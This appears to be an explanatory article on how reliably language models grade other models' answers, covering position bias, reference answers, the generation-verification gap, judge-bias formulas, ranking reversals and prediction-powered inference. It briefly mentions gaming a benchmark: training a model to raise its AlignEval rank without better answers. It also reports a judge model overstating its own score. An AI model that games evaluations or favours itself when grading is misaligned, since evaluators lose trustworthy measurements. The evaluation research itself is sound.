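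The best judge on one benchmark was often not the best on another. Llama 3.3 70B came fifth on MT-Bench, which records human preferences, but twentieth on JudgeBench, which has objectively correct verdicts. Some of these differences in rank mean little, because the judges' scores on MT-Bench were so close together. But JudgeBench scores ranged from 0.27 to 0.88, so Llama's low rank there reflects a real weakness. Only Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro finished in the top three on all three benchmarks. Norman and colleagues switched off the models' extended reasoning, and the results might differ with it on.

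These scores are Cohen's kappa, which corrects agreement for chance:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e},$$

where $p_o$ is the observed agreement and $p_e$ the agreement expected by chance. Norman and colleagues report that "85% agreement" on MT-Bench corresponds to a kappa of only about 0.48, and they blame chance agreement. That can't be the whole explanation. With three equally likely verdicts, 85% agreement gives a kappa of 0.78. The 85% leaves out the pairs that people called ties, while the kappa apparently includes them. The 66% agreement that Zheng and colleagues found with ties included gives 0.49, so most of the drop probably comes from the ties.

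### Replacing the judge

Benchmarks often change judges when a newer model comes out, which can change the candidates' scores even though their answers have not changed. In *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, Yang, Hou and Yang (2026) tested eight judges on four datasets. Four judges were Qwen3 models with 1.7 to 32 billion parameters, and the other four were successive releases of the MiniMax M2 model. The datasets were LLMBar, which has 419 deliberately tricky pairs, a set of 894 pairs covering many subjects, 1,997 comparisons from Chatbot Arena, and 200 graded technical answers.

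Yang and colleagues compared neighbouring models in 18 tests, and only two improvements remained significant after correction for multiple testing. Both were between the smallest Qwen3 model and the next one up, where accuracy on LLMBar rose from 46% to 62%. No MiniMax release was reliably better than the one before. The releases may still have differed, since small gains would be hard to detect, but a designer can't assume that a newer judge is better.

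The stronger judges were less biased. The flip rate on LLMBar was 32% for the smallest Qwen3 model and between 12% and 15% for the MiniMax releases. Asking the same judge several times and taking a majority vote barely helped, because the judge tended to repeat its mistakes. For the smallest Qwen3 model, accuracy rose from 46.3% with one vote to 48.2% with five.

Yang and colleagues also had pairs of judges debate, and accuracy sometimes rose by more than 30 percentage points. They don't attribute these gains to the debate itself, because their software counted any unreadable first verdict as a vote for answer A and did not record how often this happened. They recommend that researchers always report how many verdicts the parser could read and how it handled the rest.

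### Identical answers

Some tests use cases where the designer knows the right verdict without asking an expert. The simplest test shows the judge two copies of the same answer, which should tie. Usami and colleagues call a preference between them "dark current", after the signal that a light sensor produces in darkness.

They took 102 questions from RewardBench 2, a successor to RewardBench, and tested two judges with a neutral prompt and a strict one. Neither judge ever preferred one copy to the other. Zero errors in 102 trials still allows a true error rate of up to 2.9% at 95% confidence, since $0.971^{102} \approx 0.05$.

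But a judge that always declares a tie would also pass this test. Usami and colleagues therefore added pairs in which one answer was known to be better. Qwen2.5-32B chose the better answer 82% of the time with the neutral prompt but only 59% with the strict one, mainly because it declared many more ties. gpt-oss-120b preferred one copy to the other in only 2 of 102 trials with the neutral prompt, yet it chose the better answer 89% of the time.

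A judge that passes the test with identical copies can also still have position bias. Llama-3.1-8B declared a tie for all 40 pairs of identical, non-empty answers. Usami and colleagues then gave it 60 pairs of differently worded answers that met the same requirements, and it picked the same position in both orders for 58 of them. The test with copies can rule out a judge that prefers one of two identical answers, but the designer still has to swap the order of different answers to check for position bias.

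### Answers damaged on purpose

A designer can also make an answer worse and check whether the judge detects the change. The *Judge Reliability Harness* (Dev, Sloan and colleagues, 2026), a free tool from the research organisation RAND, automates this. A language model rewrites an answer so that it clearly breaks the grading rules, which should change the judge's verdict. Other rewrites alter only the layout, wording or length, and should leave the verdict unchanged. People can review the rewrites before the judge grades them.

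Dev and colleagues tried the tool on four benchmarks, using a different set of four judges for one of them. For AgentHarm, which tests whether AI agents carry out harmful requests, they edited 16 records of agents' actions so that each broke a rule. Claude Opus 4.5 caught 11 of the violations, and GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Llama 4 Maverick each caught 14. A difference of three records is too small to rank the judges, but any miss is useful to a designer who can see exactly what the judge overlooked. People had to correct 14 of the 16 edited records before the test, so it still required human work.

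Results for harmless changes need to be compared with how judges score unchanged text. When judges scored exact copies of student essays on a scale of 1 to 6, they gave the expected score only 38% of the time. They gave it 35% to 53% of the time after layout changes and 60% of the time after paraphrasing. Dev and colleagues conclude that changes of layout disturb judges more than changes of wording, but with ten essays per test, the layout results look much like the judges' ordinary inconsistency.

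Testing a judge on deliberately damaged answers can rule it out if it misses the kind of error the designer planted. The test gives little evidence about whether the judge would catch other kinds of error, which may depend on whether it can solve the task itself.

### Rewording the prompt

A judge's scores should not depend on trivial changes to its instructions, such as a typo. In *Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory*, Choi, Park and colleagues (2026) gave seven judges four versions of each grading prompt: the original, one with typos, one with extra line breaks and one with synonyms. They analysed the scores with item response theory, which exam boards use to estimate pupils' ability and question difficulty together.

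In their version, each answer $j$ has a hidden quality $\theta_j$, and each version $p$ of the prompt has its own standards. The chance that the answer gets a score of at least $k$ is

$$P(Y_{pj} \ge k) = \frac{1}{1 + \exp(-\alpha_p(\theta_j - \beta_{pk}))}.$$

Here $\beta_{pk}$ is the threshold, the quality at which the chance is 50%, and $\alpha_p$ is how sharply the scores respond to quality. Suppose $\alpha_p = 2$ and the threshold for a score of 4 is 0.5. An answer of quality 0.5 then has a 50% chance of scoring at least 4. If a typo raises the threshold to 1.0, the chance falls to 27%, so the typo has made the judge stricter.

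Choi and colleagues calculate two numbers from this model. The first measures how much the estimated quality of answers with the same score varies from one version of the prompt to another, and they accept values below 0.1. When the judges graded the fluency of news summaries, it was 0.06 for GPT-4o and 0.60 for GPT-4o mini. No judge passed on every criterion. The test can rule out a judge whose scores depend on trivial changes in the prompt's wording, but passing it doesn't show that the scores are right. Choi and colleagues compare the scores with human ratings separately.

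Their second number, marginal reliability, is the share of variation in the quality estimates that is not estimation error:

$$\rho = \frac{V}{V + E},$$

where $V$ is how much the estimated qualities vary across the answers and $E$ is the average error variance of a single estimate. They say that a low value means a model lacks the basic capability to be a judge. Zhu (2026), in *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges*, objects that it also depends on the answers. If they are all about equally good, there is little variation to find, and even an excellent judge will get a low value.

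Zhu shows that KR-20, an older reliability statistic, can fail to reflect a judge's accuracy. Claude Haiku 4.5 checked 180 short science answers against ten-point checklists. KR-20 was 0.522 for its verdicts and 0.523 for the correct ones, so a perfect judge would have scored almost the same. In simulations where the judge's error rate stayed constant, changing only how much the answers differed in quality moved KR-20 from 0.01 to 0.68.

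I find this objection convincing. Rewording the prompt can still show whether a judge is stable, but designers shouldn't decide whether to use it from a single reliability coefficient. A few labels are more informative. Using the correct verdicts, Zhu found that Haiku accepted 10.4% of the points missing from an answer and rejected only 0.1% of those present. Five of the 130 checklist lines accounted for 25 of its 85 errors, so a designer would know which lines to rewrite.

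## When a model can recognise a correct answer

Swapping two answers or damaging one can expose a bad judge, but a good judge still needs a way to tell right from wrong without a reference answer. If a candidate says that 2 is a root of $4x^3 - 9x - 14$, the judge can solve the equation itself and compare results, or it can substitute 2 and see that the value is 0. Solving the equation requires a judge that can do the task, but substitution can work even for a judge that would never have found the root, because checking a root is easier than finding one.

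### The generation-verification gap

The generation-verification gap is the difference between how hard it is to produce a correct answer and how hard it is to check one. Sudoku has a large gap. Filling in the grid can take a long search, but to verify a completed grid you only have to check that each row, column and box contains the digits 1 to 9 and that the printed clues are still in place. A program that comes with tests is similar, because the tests may run in seconds however long the program took to write. A program that passes them can still fail on a case they don't cover.

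The gap nearly disappears for a closed-book fact, which a model has to supply from memory. A judge given the answer "the capital of France is Paris" has no procedure for checking it, so if the judge hasn't learned the capital, its grade is a guess.

Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026), in *The Future of Facts*, call the first kind of gap computational and the second factual. They add an aesthetic kind, as when a reader recognises great prose without being able to write it. One of their measures uses a model's verdicts on its own answers. If $g$ is the share of its answers that are right and $v$ the share of its verdicts that are right, the gap is

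$$\Delta = v - g.$$

A model that approves all its answers has $v = g$, so its gap is zero. Suppose a model gets 60% of its answers right, accepts 90% of those and rejects half of the wrong ones. Then $v = 0.6 \times 0.9 + 0.4 \times 0.5 = 0.74$, and the gap is 0.14. The formula can mislead on hard tasks, though. A model that is right 20% of the time and rejects every answer has a gap of 0.6, although its verdicts contain no information. For their main results, Davidson and colleagues avoid this by subtracting the score of the best constant verdict.

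A further experiment tested whether models really show no gap between recognising a correct fact and producing it. The researchers invented 150 facts, such as the cure for a made-up disease, and trained eight small models on ten paraphrases of each. The models consistently learnt to recognise the right answer before they could produce it. At some points in training, a model could check a fact with accuracy well above chance but almost never recall it. The gap usually closed with more training.

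GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3 Flash showed the same pattern on real share prices, basketball scores and lottery numbers. They could neither recall nor recognise the most obscure facts, and could do both for the best-documented ones. The facts they could recognise but not recall fell between these extremes. A judge may therefore be able to check some facts it couldn't recall, but probably not the obscure ones, where checking would help a benchmark most.

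A model can also answer a question correctly but fail to reject a wrong answer to it. When Davidson and colleagues retrained the models on a changed version of a fact, the models gave the new answer but accepted both the new and the old one as correct. Such a model, used as a judge, would accept an outdated answer that it would not give when asked the question.

### When the judge can't answer the question

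Most benchmark questions are neither Sudokus nor bare facts. Researchers collected human labels for 1,200 model answers to find out how much a judge's own ability matters for such questions. The questions came from MT-Bench and a new set of 160 business and finance questions with reference answers written by experts. Many of MT-Bench's reference answers were wrong, so the researchers corrected those first.

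Five judges graded the answers with no reference, with their own answer as the reference, or with a human-written reference. The researchers also checked whether each judge could answer each question itself. The table shows Cohen's kappa between three of the judges and the human labels, for one of the two grading formats.

| Judge | Its own answer to the question | No reference | Own answer as reference | Human-written reference |
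|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Right | 0.78 | 0.86 | 0.92 |
| GPT-4o | Wrong | 0.30 | 0.16 | 0.83 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | Right | 0.79 | 0.86 | 0.93 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | Wrong | 0.39 | 0.35 | 0.92 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | Right | 0.65 | 0.69 | 0.78 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | Wrong | 0.21 | 0.14 | 0.63 |

Without a reference, GPT-4o's agreement with people fell from 0.78 to 0.30 on questions that it couldn't answer, and from 0.46 to 0.16 in the other format. A human-written reference raised its agreement to 0.83 even though these questions are harder, which suggests that it had mostly lacked the answer rather than the ability to compare.

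Some designers ask the judge to answer the question first and then grade against its own answer, a method that *Do Before You Judge* (2025) explores. The table shows that GPT-4o graded better with its own answer when that answer was right, and worse when it was wrong. A designer without labels can't tell whether the judge's answer is right.

A good reference can matter more than a good judge. Qwen 2.5 7B reached 0.63 on the questions it had failed when it was given human-written references. GPT-4o, a much stronger model, reached only 0.16 on its own failures when it used its own answers as references. The comparison is rough because the two sets of questions differ. On the questions each model could answer, GPT-4o with its own answers still did better than Qwen with human references, 0.86 to 0.78.

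Reference answers written by GPT-4o worked nearly as well as human-written ones once people had confirmed that they were correct. Slightly wrong references could be worse than none, because the judges then marked correct answers as wrong. As a judge, GPT-4o occasionally disregarded the error in a reference. When one swapped the definitions of an annuity and a retirement account, GPT-4o pointed out the discrepancy and accepted the candidate's correct answer.

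All five judges date from 2024, but newer models also depend heavily on references. *To Jev or Not to Jev* (2026) tested 14 cheap judges designed for quick decisions. When GPT-5.6 had written a reference answer, the judges were right 87% to 93% of the time, about as often as GPT-5.6 when it reasoned before judging (91%). Without a reference, the best of them fell 8 points behind. GPT-5.6 was right only 74% of the time when it judged without reasoning. Writing one reference and calling the cheap judge Jev sixteen times cost half a cent per question, compared with eight cents for GPT-5.6 with reasoning. A strong model can therefore solve each question once and leave the comparisons to a weaker one, but the weaker model will then probably repeat the strong model's mistakes.

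### JudgeBench and harder tests

*JudgeBench* (Tan, Zhuang and colleagues, 2024) starts from the idea that a model that can't reliably answer a question will also struggle to tell its right answers from its wrong ones. The researchers took questions with known answers from exams, logic puzzles, mathematics competitions and coding contests, and had GPT-4o answer each one several times. They kept only the questions it sometimes got right and sometimes got wrong, and paired a right answer with a wrong one, which gave 350 pairs. Both answers in a pair came from the same model, so a judge couldn't pick the winner by recognising a better model's style.

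Each judge received every pair in both orders, and contradictory verdicts counted as an error. Tan and colleagues found that many strong models, including GPT-4o, did only slightly better than guessing. Reward models, which developers train specifically to score answers, reached 59% to 64%, according to the survey *From LLM Reasoning to Autonomous AI Agents* (2025).

JudgeBench is now close to saturated. Claude Opus scored 94.4% on it in *To Jev or Not to Jev*, and the most likely reason is that current models can solve questions that GPT-4o could not. The paper also tested a way to save money, in which a cheap judge decides first and only its least confident verdicts go to Opus. On LLMBar, which tests whether an answer follows instructions, this system came within a point of Opus's accuracy when it sent Opus 10% of the pairs. On JudgeBench, it had to send 41% to 60% of the pairs to come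 within about three points. Judging correctness on hard questions still seems to require a model that can answer them.

A judge can score well on JudgeBench without being able to find every mistake in a long argument, because it only has to choose between two answers and can often do that by working out the final result. *Reasoning Jury* (2026) used a harder benchmark, Hard2Verify, in which the judge has to find the faulty steps. GPT-5.4 led with a combined score of 83.9, and Claude Opus 4.6 came second with 73.7. When Opus reported a fault, it was right 82% of the time, but it missed more than a third of the real faults.

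Such faults are easy to miss in a mathematical proof because a step can look sound but fail in one case. Checking a proof should still be easier than writing one, since a reader can follow an argument they could not have invented. On a problem from the 2024 Putnam, an American university mathematics competition, OpenAI's o3-mini-high applied an argument to $n = 2$ that works only from $n = 3$ upwards. When asked to grade the same proof in a new chat, o3-mini-high gave it full marks in all four attempts. DeepSeek's R1 found the flaw in two of four attempts.

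Asking the same model to grade an answer again may not help much. In *Mind the Gap* (2024), models checked each answer to a set of school mathematics problems 64 times, and the larger models' verdicts on most answers hardly varied.

Newer judges are better at recognising correct answers, and even cheap ones can be useful. *Cost-Effective Automated Judging of Natural-Language Mathematical Proofs* (2026) found that GPT-OSS-120B did no worse than Claude Opus 4.7 at deciding whether a proof should pass, at about a hundredth of the cost. If GPT-OSS-120B couldn't have written these proofs, this is a generation-verification gap. Opus was still better at ranking proofs by quality. Its scores had a rank correlation of 0.72 with human scores, compared with 0.62 to 0.68 for the cheap judges.

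### Ranking models by how well they judge

If judging depends on being able to do the task, the best judges should also give the best answers. *On Evaluating LLM Alignment by Evaluating LLMs as Judges* (Liu, Liu and Cohan, 2025) tested this with 15 models. It defines generation-evaluation consistency as the correlation between two rankings of the models, one by the quality of their answers and one by the quality of their verdicts.

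Both rankings need a judge of quality, and Liu and colleagues used GPT-4o, which they call the oracle. For the first ranking, GPT-4o compared each model's answers with those of an older GPT-4. For the second, the models judged the same pairs of answers, and Liu and colleagues measured how closely their verdicts matched GPT-4o's. They discarded every pair for which GPT-4o's verdict changed when they swapped the order of the answers, about half of the total.

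The two rankings had a correlation of 0.97 on the 500 difficult prompts of the Arena-Hard benchmark. The correlation was 0.79 without the filter and generally much lower with weaker models as the oracle.

The 0.97 correlation is weaker evidence than it seems because GPT-4o decided both rankings. A model whose judgments match GPT-4o's will write answers that GPT-4o rates highly and also give the verdicts that GPT-4o would give. The correlation shows that models resemble GPT-4o to a similar degree in both roles, but not that they are good at both. It also only compares models with each other, so a model can rank high on both lists and still misjudge its own answers.

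Liu and colleagues turned the idea into a benchmark, AlignEval, which ranks models by how well their verdicts on 2,671 fixed pairs match an answer key. No judge has to read a new model's answers, so testing one takes few resources. They made one version with GPT-4o's verdicts as the key and another with Claude 3.7 Sonnet's, and the choice clearly affected the rankings. Claude 3.5 Sonnet came first of 23 models with Claude 3.7 Sonnet's key and tenth with GPT-4o's. An earlier version of GPT-4o came second with GPT-4o's key and joint seventh with Claude 3.7 Sonnet's.

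Human votes from Chatbot Arena provide a check independent of the oracle. AlignEval's rankings correlated with the human ranking at 0.86 or 0.89, depending on the key. This is good evidence that, across models that differ widely in ability, those that judge well also tend to answer well. However, IFEval, a simple test in which a program checks whether the model followed instructions, had a higher correlation on its own (0.92), and combining it with AlignEval gave 0.95. Liu and colleagues warn that a developer could raise a model's AlignEval rank by training it to judge well, without improving its answers.

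### Creative writing and other open-ended work

A model judging short stories can try to predict which one people will prefer, since there is no correct answer to work out and no fixed procedure for checking quality. *LitBench* (Fein, Russo and colleagues, 2026) tested this with pairs of stories that people had posted on a Reddit forum in response to the same prompt. The story with clearly more upvotes counted as the better one, but only if it had been posted later, so that extra time online couldn't explain its lead. Readers also tended to favour longer stories, so Fein and colleagues removed pairs until length no longer predicted the winner. This left 2,480 pairs for testing.

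Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best of the general-purpose judges, picked the more popular story 73% of the time. Small models trained on 43,827 other pairs reached 78%. Training a judge to explain its reasoning before choosing lowered its accuracy to 72%. Reasoning had the opposite effect when GPT-5.6 was the judge, perhaps because reasoning helps a judge solve problems and comparing stories doesn't involve solving one. The story judges date from 2025 or earlier, so newer ones may do better.

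The trained judge did much worse on stories written by models. Fein and colleagues had GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o write 64 stories for each of 40 prompts and showed people the stories that the judge ranked best and worst. People preferred the top-ranked story only 56.4% of the time. That's a weak result for a choice between the top and bottom of 64 stories, though Fein and colleagues regard it as support for the judge. On four of five other writing benchmarks, the judge was close to chance. It had apparently learnt what one forum's readers upvote, and this didn't transfer well to other writing.

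Judges often disagree about open-ended answers because they weight qualities differently. *JudgeProfile* (Cao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) had 21 judges compare pairs of answers overall and on 87 separate qualities, such as clarity and detail. In one case, 19 judges split 11 to 8 over two home workout plans. All 19 rated the second plan more specific, and all 18 that gave a consistent verdict on insight rated the first more insightful. The judges differed in which of these two qualities they gave more weight.

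Across the whole dataset, judges that picked different winners still agreed on 86% of the comparisons of single qualities, but they agreed on only 66% when the quality was whether the final answer was correct. Better instructions about what to value can't settle a disagreement about correctness, because at least one judge is wrong.

A modest number of human labels can help with matters of taste. Cao and colleagues kept each judge's separate verdicts on each quality and used labels to learn how much to weight each quality. Average agreement with the labels rose from 66% to 72%, and in the three datasets where they varied the number of labels, the gains levelled off after 128 to 256 labels.

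A detailed rubric is another way to tell the judge what matters. *FrontierFinance* (2026) found that a rubric raised the correlation between a judge's scores and those of human experts on financial tasks from 0.20 to 0.62. The judge still scored the models' work too generously.

### Stronger candidates and ageing judges

A judge that relies on solving the task will grade less reliably as candidates overtake it. Better candidates gain mainly on hard questions, where the judge's verdicts are least reliable, so it can also rank the candidates in the wrong order.

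Some developers train a smaller model specifically to judge, and such a judge can also go out of date. In *On the Shelf Life of Fine-Tuned LLM-Judges*, Singh, Xu and colleagues (2026) trained three models on pairs of right and wrong answers to competition-style mathematics problems, using three training methods. The answers came from older models that solved 17% to 26% of the problems. The team then tested the judges on answers from mostly newer models that solved 42% to 50%. Accuracy fell by 0.9 to 6.2 points in all nine combinations of model and training method.

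Judges trained on the weaker models' answers seem to do worse on the stronger models' answers at least partly because their training is outdated. Judges trained on the stronger models' answers did better on those than on the weaker models' answers in eight of nine cases. The stronger models' mistakes might also be harder to spot. Retraining on the stronger models' answers improved accuracy on them by 0.3 to 7.6 points. The retrained judges lost at most 3.3 points on the weaker models' answers, and some improved.

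Nearly all the judges also did worse, by up to 10 points, on questions they hadn't seen in training, even when the answers came from the same models. A developer who keeps changing the questions to avoid memorisation may therefore need to retrain the judge, and retraining it in this way requires new correct answers.

### Conditions for leaving out the reference answer

This evidence supports grading without a reference answer when the judge can solve nearly all the questions, or when it can reliably perform a check that is easier than the task. Otherwise, the judge needs a correct reference. A stronger model can write one, but someone still has to confirm it is correct. For open-ended work, the judge needs human preferences about the same kind of work, and its scores then predict those people's preferences.

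A designer without labels can't easily tell whether the first condition holds. They can have the judge answer each question several times and set aside the questions on which its answers differ. Like other consistency checks, this misses mistakes the judge makes every time.

A labelled sample is safer, as long as the designer reports the agreement rate separately for questions the judge can and can't answer. Suppose the judge agrees with the labels on 95% of the questions it can answer and 60% of those it can't. If it can answer 90% of the questions, its overall agreement rate is 91.5%, which looks reassuring. On a harder benchmark where it can answer only half, its overall rate would be 77.5%.

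## Why an accurate judge can still rank models wrongly

A judge that can answer most of the questions still makes some mistakes. The ranking doesn't change if those mistakes lower every candidate's score by the same amount, but a weaker candidate can rank above a stronger one if they lower the stronger one's score more. The agreement rate measures how often the judge is wrong but not which candidates lose points as a result, so a high rate doesn't guarantee a correct ranking.

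### From the true score to the judge's score

Dorner and colleagues describe how a judge treats one candidate with three numbers:

- $b$ is the candidate's true score, the share of its answers that are right.
- $p$ is the share of its right answers that the judge accepts.
- $q$ is the share of its wrong answers that the judge rejects.

The judge's score for the candidate, $a$, counts the right answers it accepts and the wrong answers it fails to reject:

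$$a = pb + (1-q)(1-b).$$

If $p$ and $q$ are the same for two candidates, subtracting one score from the other gives

$$a_1 - a_2 = (p+q-1)(b_1-b_2).$$

The better candidate therefore gets the higher score whenever $p+q$ is greater than 1. A judge that accepts answers at random has $p+q=1$ and gives both candidates the same score. Any imperfect judge also shrinks the gap between their scores. With $p=0.9$ and $q=0.6$, candidates with true scores of 0.90 and 0.80 get 0.85 and 0.80, which halves the gap.

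The gap can shrink much further. AICET's *LLM-As-a-Judge Bias*, from the National University of Singapore, tested 14 models as judges of feedback on 366 faulty programs by high-school students. The judges accepted over 96% of the correct feedback but rejected less than 25% of the incorrect feedback. With $p=0.96$ and $q=0.25$, a gap of 10 points becomes about 2. The order is still right on average, but distinguishing candidates at 0.90 and 0.80 would take about twelve times as many questions as with correct labels.

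The order can reverse when $p$ or $q$ differs between candidates. Suppose the judge in the first example accepts only 82% of the stronger candidate's right answers, perhaps because many of them are to questions that the judge can't solve. That candidate's score falls to $0.82 \times 0.9 + 0.4 \times 0.1 = 0.778$, below the weaker candidate's 0.80. The agreement rate is

$$bp + (1-b)q,$$

which comes to about 80% for the stronger candidate and 84% for the weaker one. Neither figure would alarm a designer.

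Judge bias is the judge's score minus the true score:

$$a - b = (1-q)(1-b) - (1-p)b.$$

The first term is the score a candidate gains from wrong answers that the judge accepts, and the second is the score it loses from right answers that the judge rejects. In the example, the two terms cancel for the weaker candidate, while the stronger one has a judge bias of −0.122. This difference in bias is larger than the true gap of 0.10, so the weaker candidate ranks above the stronger one.

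A medical test that errs more often in one group distorts comparisons between groups, a problem epidemiologists have known about since the 1950s. In *Validating the Comparison, Not Just the Scorer*, Crayton (2026) found the same problem in a comparison of prompts. Six models answered questions about cities, films and scientists that don't exist, and an automatic scorer flagged unsupported claims. The scorer looked good overall when checked against another model's labels, with an F1 of 0.916 (a combined measure of false alarms and misses, where 1 is perfect). But its false-alarm rate ranged from 2.6% for one prompt to 33.3% for another. With 48 answers per prompt, some of that spread could be chance. On a larger matched set, a prompt expressing confidence in the model's knowledge seemed to raise unsupported claims by 9.3 points when the scorer did the labeling. With the other model's labels,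 the rise was 2.3 points, which was too small to distinguish from zero.

### A measured reversal

*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) measured $p$ and $q$ separately for two small models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B, on MMLU-Pro. The table shows the results for the biology questions, with Mistral Large as the judge.

| | Gemma 3 12B | Qwen 2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|
| True score | 0.766 | 0.718 |
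| Right answers accepted ($p$) | 0.746 | 0.988 |
| Wrong answers rejected ($q$) | 0.348 | 0.395 |
| Judge's score | 0.699 | 0.826 |

(The values of $p$ and $q$ come from a labelled third of the questions and the scores from the rest, so they don't fit the formula exactly.)

Gemma was 5 points better than Qwen, but the judge scored it 13 points behind, mainly because it rejected a quarter of Gemma's right answers and almost none of Qwen's. A second judge, Gemma 4 31B, scored Gemma, an older model from its own family, 11.5 points behind Qwen.

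Fiedler's setup may exaggerate the problem. The judges saw each candidate's reasoning with the final answer removed and had to decide whether it led to the correct answer, so they could reject a right answer if its reasoning was thin. Both judges accepted exactly the same share of Gemma's right answers, which suggests that the share depended on something about those answers. Still, many real judges also read explanations, and candidates differ in how fully they explain their answers.

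The two candidates were practically tied on the mathematics questions, but both judges put Gemma about 4 points behind. In law and engineering, one judge came close to the true difference in each subject, but only because its errors for the two candidates happened to cancel.

### What an agreement rate guarantees

An agreement rate of $r$ means that the judge is wrong about a share $1-r$ of a candidate's answers. If it wrongly accepts all of those answers, its judge bias is $+(1-r)$, and if it wrongly rejects them all, the bias is $-(1-r)$. As Dorner and colleagues point out, one candidate could suffer the second kind of error while its rival benefits from the first. An agreement rate alone therefore guarantees the order of two candidates only if their true scores differ by more than

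$$2(1-r).$$

At 85% agreement, the candidates would have to be 30 points apart to guarantee that the judge ranks them correctly. Leading models often differ by only a few points, and a gap of 2 points would require more than 99% agreement for each candidate.

A judge can reach a high agreement rate without telling right answers from wrong ones. If a candidate is right 90% of the time and the judge accepts 90% of its answers at random, the judge's verdicts are correct for $0.9 \times 0.9 + 0.1 \times 0.1 = 82\%$ of the answers. The judge bias is zero, but the verdicts contain no information about which answers are right. Fiedler recommends reporting $p+q-1$ separately for each candidate. This value is zero for such a judge.

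Conversely, a judge with a low agreement rate can rank models correctly. Dorner and colleagues simulated a judge that answered 60% of MMLU's questions correctly and chose a random wrong answer for the rest. It preserved the true ranking almost perfectly because its mistakes were unrelated to the candidates' answers. On a four-option test, such a judge accepts 60% of every candidate's right answers and rejects about 87% of the wrong ones, so a 10-point accuracy gap between two candidates shrinks to a little under 5 points.

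The guarantee covers the worst case, and real judges often do better. *Blind Men and the Elephant* (2026) used GPT-5.6 Sol to grade four leading models on their recall of little-known facts, and three graduate students graded the same answers. The judge and the students agreed on 90% to 93% of each model's answers, which guarantees the correct order only for models at least 14 to 20 points apart. The true gaps between neighbouring models were as small as 1.5 points, but the judge still ranked all four correctly. It overstated every score by a similar amount, between 0.9 and 2.0 points, so the order didn't change. GPT-5.6 Sol was also one of the candidates and overstated its own score the most, which would have put it ahead of Claude Opus 4.8 if Claude's true lead had been less than a point.

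*ARE-bench* (2026), a test of research agents, gives similar evidence without human labels. When the researchers replaced one judge with another, 93% of 9,874 verdicts stayed the same. Qwen was more lenient, passing 648 items that DeepSeek had failed and failing only 67 that DeepSeek had passed. This seems to have raised most candidates' scores by similar amounts, since most changes in rank were between neighbours. The comparison can't show which judge was right, and the two might share a bias towards the same candidate. But it suggests that the immediate danger is misranking candidates with close scores, which are usually the ones people want to compare.

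### Using the judge's own answers as the key

When the judge's own answers serve as the key, the ranking can turn upside down if the candidates are better than the judge.

Suppose a judge answers 80 of 100 yes-or-no questions correctly. Candidate A gets the same 80 right and 5 more, so its true score is 85. Candidate B gets the same 80 right and 15 more, so its true score is 95. The judge is also wrong on the 15 questions that A gets wrong, and with only two options, they must have given the same answer. The judge therefore agrees with A on $80+15=95$ questions and gives it 95 points. B shares only 5 of the judge's mistakes, so it gets $80+5=85$ points.

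Dorner and colleagues prove the general result. If every candidate is right wherever the judge is right, and each question has two possible answers, then

$$\text{judge's score} = \text{judge's accuracy} + \text{candidate's error rate}.$$

The more mistakes a candidate makes, the higher it scores, so the ranking is exactly reversed.

Real candidates don't meet this condition perfectly, but earlier research on classifiers found that a better classifier usually gets almost every question right that a worse one does. Offering more than two answer options also helps, because two models can then give different wrong answers. But models often choose the same wrong answer, which inflates their scores when one grades the other.

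Dorner and colleagues tested this on MMLU, which has four options per question. They corrected some of Claude Sonnet's wrong answers to create two imaginary models, one 5 points better than the original and the other 10 points better, then marked all three using GPT-4's answers as the key. Although GPT-4 was right 84% of the time, its key ranked the models in reverse order, with the original first and the most accurate last.

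Dorner and colleagues also ranked the ten models that led HELM, a public leaderboard, as of July 2024. When they used Llama 3 70B's answers as the answer key, the ranking changed substantially but did not fully reverse. Llama, whose true accuracy was 79%, was one of the ten and so came first by its own key.

Matching answers is a crude form of judging. A judge that reads a candidate's working may notice its own mistake, which would then do less damage to the ranking. But a judge that solves a question before grading it and trusts its own solution does something close to matching answers.

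### Correcting the verdicts with a few labels

If a designer knew $p$ and $q$, they could work back from the judge's score to the true score:

$$b = \frac{a+q-1}{p+q-1}.$$

*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) proposes estimating $p$ and $q$ from a labelled sample and applying this correction. Reusing the same estimates for new candidates requires no new labels, but it makes the correction unreliable when the judge treats candidates differently, which is what causes the reversals. In the biology test, Fiedler corrected both scores with the error rates measured on Qwen, and the estimate for Gemma went from 13 points behind to 33 points behind. Using each model's own error rates avoided this, but the range of uncertainty ran from 64 points behind to 53 points ahead. The formula divides by $p+q-1$, which was only 0.09 for Gemma, so small errors in the estimates caused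 large errors in the corrected score.

Prediction-powered inference instead measures the judge's bias directly for each candidate. The judge grades a large number of answers, people label a small random sample of further answers, and the judge grades those too. With $N$ unlabelled answers and $n$ labelled ones, the estimate is

$$\hat{b} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\tilde{s}_i + \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n}(s_j-\tilde{s}_j),$$

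where $\tilde{s}$ is the judge's verdict and $s$ is the label. The first sum is the judge's score, and the second corrects for its average error.

Suppose the judge accepts 77.8% of the stronger candidate's unlabelled answers. On 100 labelled answers, people accept 91 and the judge accepts 79. The judge's acceptance rate is 12 points too low on this sample, so the corrected score is $0.778+0.12=0.898$, close to the true 0.90. The corrected score equals the true score on average over many samples, however biased the judge is.

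A single estimate can still be far off, because the correction depends on only 100 labels. In this example its variance would be about twice that of simply averaging the labels and ignoring the judge. The usual solution is to blend the two estimates:

$$\hat{b}_\lambda = \lambda\hat{b} + (1-\lambda)\frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n}s_j.$$

With $\lambda=0$ the judge has no influence, and the best value of $\lambda$ depends on how closely the judge's verdicts follow the labels. Here the best value is about 0.22 if there are many unlabelled answers, so the result depends mostly on the labels.

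*AutoEval Done Right* (Boyeau et al., 2024) applied this method to Chatbot Arena, using GPT-4's verdicts and some of the human votes to estimate how often GPT-3.5 Turbo beat other chatbots. With the verdicts added, 100 human votes gave estimates as precise as up to 150 votes would have given alone. The paper also ranked five image classifiers, using each one's confidence in its own answers in place of a judge. This again had the effect of adding about 50% more labels, and the rankings were closer to the truth than those based on labels alone.

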